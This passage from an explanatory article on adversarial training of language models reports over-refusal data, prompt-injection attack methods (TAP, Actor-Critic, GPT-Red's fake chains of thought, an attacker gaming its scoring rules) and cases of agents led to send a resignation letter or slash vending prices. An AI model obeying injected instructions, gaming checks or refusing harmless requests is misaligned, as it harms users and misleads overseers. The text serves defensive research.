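Across a few versions of Gemma, Xhonneux's group found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to explain the connection. They studied a simplified transformer that reads $N$ worked examples of a linear rule and applies it to a new input. Training perturbs the examples' embeddings by up to $\varepsilon$. The later attacker changes the last $M$ examples themselves, by up to $\rho$ each. They proved that the error under this attack is at most of the order of

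$$\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4} + \text{constant},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix that produces the embeddings, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger training budget $\varepsilon$ lowers this bound, even though the attacker never touches the embeddings.

The proof covers a model without the non-linear steps of a real transformer, on a task that doesn't involve refusal. A model can also satisfy the bound by ignoring its input, because a very large $\varepsilon$ in the formula for the trained model shrinks every prediction towards zero. The equivalent for a chat model would be refusing every request.

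### Refusing harmless requests

The most visible drawback of this training is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". It had apparently learned to refuse commands, because the harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands. Xhonneux's group point out that standard tests miss this problem because they usually leave out chat formatting. When the group asked the models 5,700 MMLU questions with that formatting, R2D2 refused 308, an embedding-trained Zephyr refused 217, and Mistral with CAT refused 20.

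Stronger training can make models refuse more harmless requests. Adding WARDEN to CAPO on Zephyr cut the average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama 3, Zhang and colleagues reduced the success rate of all four attacks to zero with one version of WARDEN, but the model answered only 65% of harmless requests. With the other version, the model answered all of them and the attack success rate was 4.5%.

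In Chen's comparison, targeted LAT nearly quadrupled refusals of borderline requests on all three models. Target-free LAT did better on Qwen and Llama, though its training data included 1,000 borderline requests from the same benchmark, which probably helped. With target-free LAT, each model's average accuracy on three academic tests fell by less than three points.

Fu and Wang found larger losses when they measured how often judges preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. They also tested ER-CAT, which adds a penalty to CAT to keep the singular values that appear in their bound close together.

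| Model | Preferred, original | Preferred, CAT | Preferred, ER-CAT | PAIR success, CAT | PAIR success, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 15.2% | 13.6% |
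| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 4.4% | 3.6% |

CAT made every model's answers much worse, and Mistral became nearly useless by this measure. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT always produced either better answers and less robustness to PAIR, or the reverse, but the tradeoff was good for Vicuna and Llama 2. It is hard to attribute this to the penalty, because Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of the weight it had in CAT, and changing the penalty's strength made little consistent difference.

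### Adaptive attacks and longer conversations

The tests so far used attacks designed for ordinary chat models. Xhonneux's group also tried an attack that its designers call adaptive. It succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-Mini and on none against the versions trained with CAT and CAPO. But the researchers ran the attack with its published commands rather than redesigning it for their defence, a shortcut that Tramèr's group had criticised in image research.

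Without a limit, the embedding attack broke every model. This test was partly a sanity check, since a failed attack would have suggested gradient masking. The attack's success also shows that the harmful knowledge is still in the models. Anyone who can download a model's weights can attack its embeddings directly, so this training offers little protection once the weights are public.

An outside comparison suggests that LAT's robustness extends to realistic prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used targeted LAT as a baseline for their own defence, which adjusts a model's internal features while it runs. Their jailbreaks included well-known templates and persuasive rewrites. LAT made three of the four models safer than their method could. On the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods were about equally safe, but LAT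 reduced the model's usefulness much more.

Longer conversations are a bigger gap in the evidence. The main tests of CAT, targeted LAT, WARDEN and target-free LAT all put the harmful request in a single prompt. R2D2-style training had given small models little protection against Crescendo's multi-turn attacks. Perturbing the hidden states might help more, because these perturbations don't depend on particular wording, but these experiments did not test that.

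## Training deployed AI agents against injected instructions, from 2025

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. AI agents, which take actions such as sending email or running code, can also be attacked through the material they read while working for an honest user. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page with a cake recipe, and the page's author has hidden a line telling AI models to finish with a poem about penguins. If the agent adds the poem, the author has carried out a prompt injection. The poem is harmless, but a hidden line could also tell the agent to forward the user's email to a stranger.

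The penguin poem is an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in third-party material. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction, usually to override rules set by the company that runs the service. Both work because a language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text in the same input and doesn't separate them perfectly. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so making models more capable doesn't remove the problem.

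Resisting prompt injection has become the main use of adversarial training in commercial products. Anyone who can send an email or publish a web page can attempt an injection, and agents can now do real damage if one succeeds. The correct behaviour is also easy to specify, because the agent should ignore the injected instruction and finish the user's task. As with a perturbed image, the attack doesn't change the right answer.

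SecAlign, an open method that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta introduced in 2024, trains for this directly. Each training input $x$ contains a user's instruction and a document into which the developer has inserted a second instruction. SecAlign then uses DPO to make the model prefer a reply to the user, $y_{\text{user}}$, over a reply to the injected instruction, $y_{\text{inj}}$:

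$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{f(y_{\text{user}}\,|\,x)}{f_0(y_{\text{user}}\,|\,x)} - \beta\log\frac{f(y_{\text{inj}}\,|\,x)}{f_0(y_{\text{inj}}\,|\,x)}\Big),$$

where $f_0$ is the original model and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, making the first reply ten times likelier and the second ten times less likely lowers the loss to 0.49.

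SecAlign's training doesn't search for the wording most likely to fool the model. Researchers later defeated it with automated attack search.

### Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind used automated search to produce the training data for Gemini 2.5. Shi's group describe tests in which a conversation contains a private item, such as the user's passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event, and the retrieved text contains an instruction to send the private item to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a working function call that contains the item.

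The attacker has to write one text $x$ without knowing the private data $d$ or the user's messages $u$, so it must work across many conversations:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{d,u}\big[\,\text{success}\big(M(u,d,x),\,d\big)\big],$$

where $M$ is the model and success is 1 or 0. The group used three ways to search for such a text:

- Actor-Critic has one model propose injections and another suggest improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the desired call.
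- Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability.
- TAP explores many rewrites and needs only Gemini's replies. It counts how many edits separate each reply from the desired call, so a call with the attacker's address but a placeholder for the passport number scores as a near miss.

Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one of the three attacks succeeded in over 70% of test conversations in every setting. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to find.

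The training dataset for Gemini 2.5 took three steps:

1. The group generated realistic conversations involving many tools, topics and kinds of private data.
2. They ran the three searches and gave the successful injections to a language model as examples, which it turned into thousands more.
3. For each successful injection, they generated a safe reply by placing a warning after the retrieved text that told Gemini not to reveal private information. They kept the replies in which the attack failed. A second model, which saw only the user's request and the reply, filtered out any that didn't fit the request.

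They then fine-tuned Gemini to give the safe replies without the warning. Because the replies came from Gemini itself, the fine-tuning changed its ordinary behaviour as little as possible. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and doesn't need written replies.

To check that the model hadn't just learned to protect particular tools, the group trained on attacks that used the email function and kept the calendar function for testing. The table shows how often attacks stole a passport number, with new attacks optimised against each model.

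| Function | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, in the training data | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, in the training data | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, in the training data | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, not in the training data | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, not in the training data | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, not in the training data | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

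The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Gemini 2.5 resisted strings of random tokens on both functions, but attacks in ordinary language still often worked, and TAP's success rate barely fell on the calendar function. Shi's group suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability offset some of the benefit of training. The two models differ in many ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

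Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust in an easier test. The group used 1,799 prompts that involved five tools absent from the fine-tuning data and contained injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. These injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. As in image research, only attacks designed against the new model showed how vulnerable it still was.

The warning from step 3 can also be used as a defence while the model is in use. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the calendar function was 10.8% against an otherwise undefended Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. Most of the protection in this case therefore came from the warning, and fine-tuning on the replies it produced seems to have transferred little of the warning's effect to the new tool. But a permanent warning can interfere when a user wants the agent to share private information.

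Shi and colleagues also dispute the idea that adversarial training must make a model less useful. The adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392, about level with other top models, on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers. A comparison with the same model without adversarial training would be stronger evidence.

### A continuous loop for the Atlas browser

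OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company keeps hardening the agent in its Atlas web browser after release. The agent can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack it. Before settling on an injection, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, see what the agent would do, and revise the draft. The simulator also returns the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outside users, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

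When the attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains an updated agent on it, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. In one example, the attacker wrote an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead.

In December 2025, OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users in response to a newly found class of attacks. The announcement includes no attack success rates, so it is hard to judge how much the retraining helped.

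### GPT-Red and self-play

In July 2026 OpenAI presented a much larger version of this approach. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker and a varied group of defending models at the same time. Each round works as follows:

1. Choose a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a defender to carry it out.
2. Choose where the attacker may place its text, such as one search result, and give it a goal, such as making the defender post a secret key to an outside address.
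3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and revise them, then submit a final version.
4. Check that this version obeys the limits. If it doesn't, the attacker's reward is zero.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieves its goal, and the defender if it resists and completes the user's task.
7. Update both models with reinforcement learning.

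Requiring the defender to complete the task matters because otherwise it could earn its reward by refusing to do anything.

This is Mądry's min-max scheme with a trained model in place of PGD. If $A_\phi$ is the attacker, $D_\theta$ the defender and $s$ the task, the objective is roughly

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A_\phi(s,\theta)}\big[\text{success of attack } a \text{ on } D_\theta(s)\big].$$

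Limits on where the attacker can write replace the perturbation budget. The attacker can alter one tool response or a small set of ordinary files, but not trusted files such as the user's own instructions to the agent. PGD starts afresh on each image, whereas GPT-Red retains what it learned from earlier attacks in its weights and also searches for a better attack within each round. The formula applies only approximately because the attacker's and defender's rewards are not exact opposites. For example, if the defender ignores the injection but fails the task, neither side gets a reward.

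GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, which made it the largest safety training run any developer had documented for a language model.

Smaller experiments support training the attacker and defender together. Defenders became more robust, and did so faster, against an attacker that was also learning than against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could test its drafts. An attacker facing only one defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks, while several defenders with different weaknesses forced it to learn about each one. Using several defenders may therefore reduce the kind of narrowness that Tseng's group suspected self-play caused in KataGo.

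Early in training, the attacker wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to write a "fake chain of thought", the group's term for text that imitates the private reasoning a model writes before answering. The defender treats this text as its own earlier reasoning and carries out the instruction. Other attacks exploited the scoring rules. For instance, when a rule banned Unicode symbols, the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic checker counted as a violation.

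OpenAI kept GPT-Red for internal use and trained GPT-5.6 on a set of its injections. Earlier versions of the attacker had already contributed to the training of several previous models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the accompanying announcement, gives three main results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading version of the model:

- It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.
- Fake chains of thought had succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and now succeeded less than 10% of the time.
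- On the hardest direct benchmark, it had six times fewer failures than OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier.

OpenAI also reports no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

### Resistance to unfamiliar attacks

The 0.05% figure covers direct injections, but indirect ones are the main danger for agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, about 75 times as often as direct ones. The rates for the other two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%.

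Both figures also come from the attacker that supplied the training data. For a harder test, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all the coding tasks for testing. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test, though errors in the automatic grading account for some of the apparent failures.

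GPT-Red was still the attacker in these tests. Wallace's group also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks recorded in a public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which people hid instructions in material that agents would read. None of these attacks worked, but they had been written to fool older models. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. When the group let it attack GPT-5.6 in the same setting, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

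Fixed collections of known attacks have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the model's safety documentation, reports that Sol scored 100% on known attacks through connected apps such as email. An earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, also scored 100%, yet GPT-Red could break nearly every model it was tested against, up to and including GPT-5.5.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, continued the GPT-Red approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which Gray Swan, an outside security company, used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. The table shows attack success rates.

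| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct, per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, indirect, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The success rate fell by a factor of 18 on GPT-Red's indirect attacks, but only by a factor of about three on Gray Swan's. The different ways of counting don't explain this gap, because if the 15 attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only a 3.5-fold drop. The improvement carries over to other people's attacks, but it is smaller than in tests with the training attacker. Gray Swan's attacks were a fixed set, so an attacker who could adapt to Astra might succeed more often.

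Astra also resisted jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation better than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI did not use the attackers from that test in training and describes them as quite different from the ones it did use, so the result is some evidence that robustness generalises.

Other developers report similar progress. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic as another company that uses reinforcement learning for adversarial training. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and the attack success rate after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. The browser result is good, but it would not be surprising even if the true failure rate were around 2%.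 The Gray Swan figure is lower than Astra's, though the two companies may have used different attacks or safeguards.

### Safeguards outside the model

The developers don't expect training to solve prompt injection. Shi and colleagues describe an academic consensus that this kind of vulnerability is "not fully solvable" through training alone. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. Seven months later, Wallace and colleagues still called robustness "far from solved".

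A capable attacker remains a threat, as a test on a vending machine in OpenAI's office showed. An AI agent ran the machine, taking orders and setting prices. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then sent the real agent a message with fabricated details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. In response, the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

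Developers therefore also limit the damage that a successful injection can do. OpenAI monitors its agents and adds safety instructions to the text they receive. It advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, and to give it specific tasks instead of telling it to take "whatever action is needed". TechRepublic recommends that ordinary software check every action against what the user has authorised, and that a person approve payments, data exports and deletions.

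OpenAI's agents also follow a confirmation policy that requires them to ask the user before certain actions, such as a purchase. In simulated office work, this policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. OpenAI made these tasks difficult with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the figures reflect an agent's own mistakes more than its response to injected instructions.
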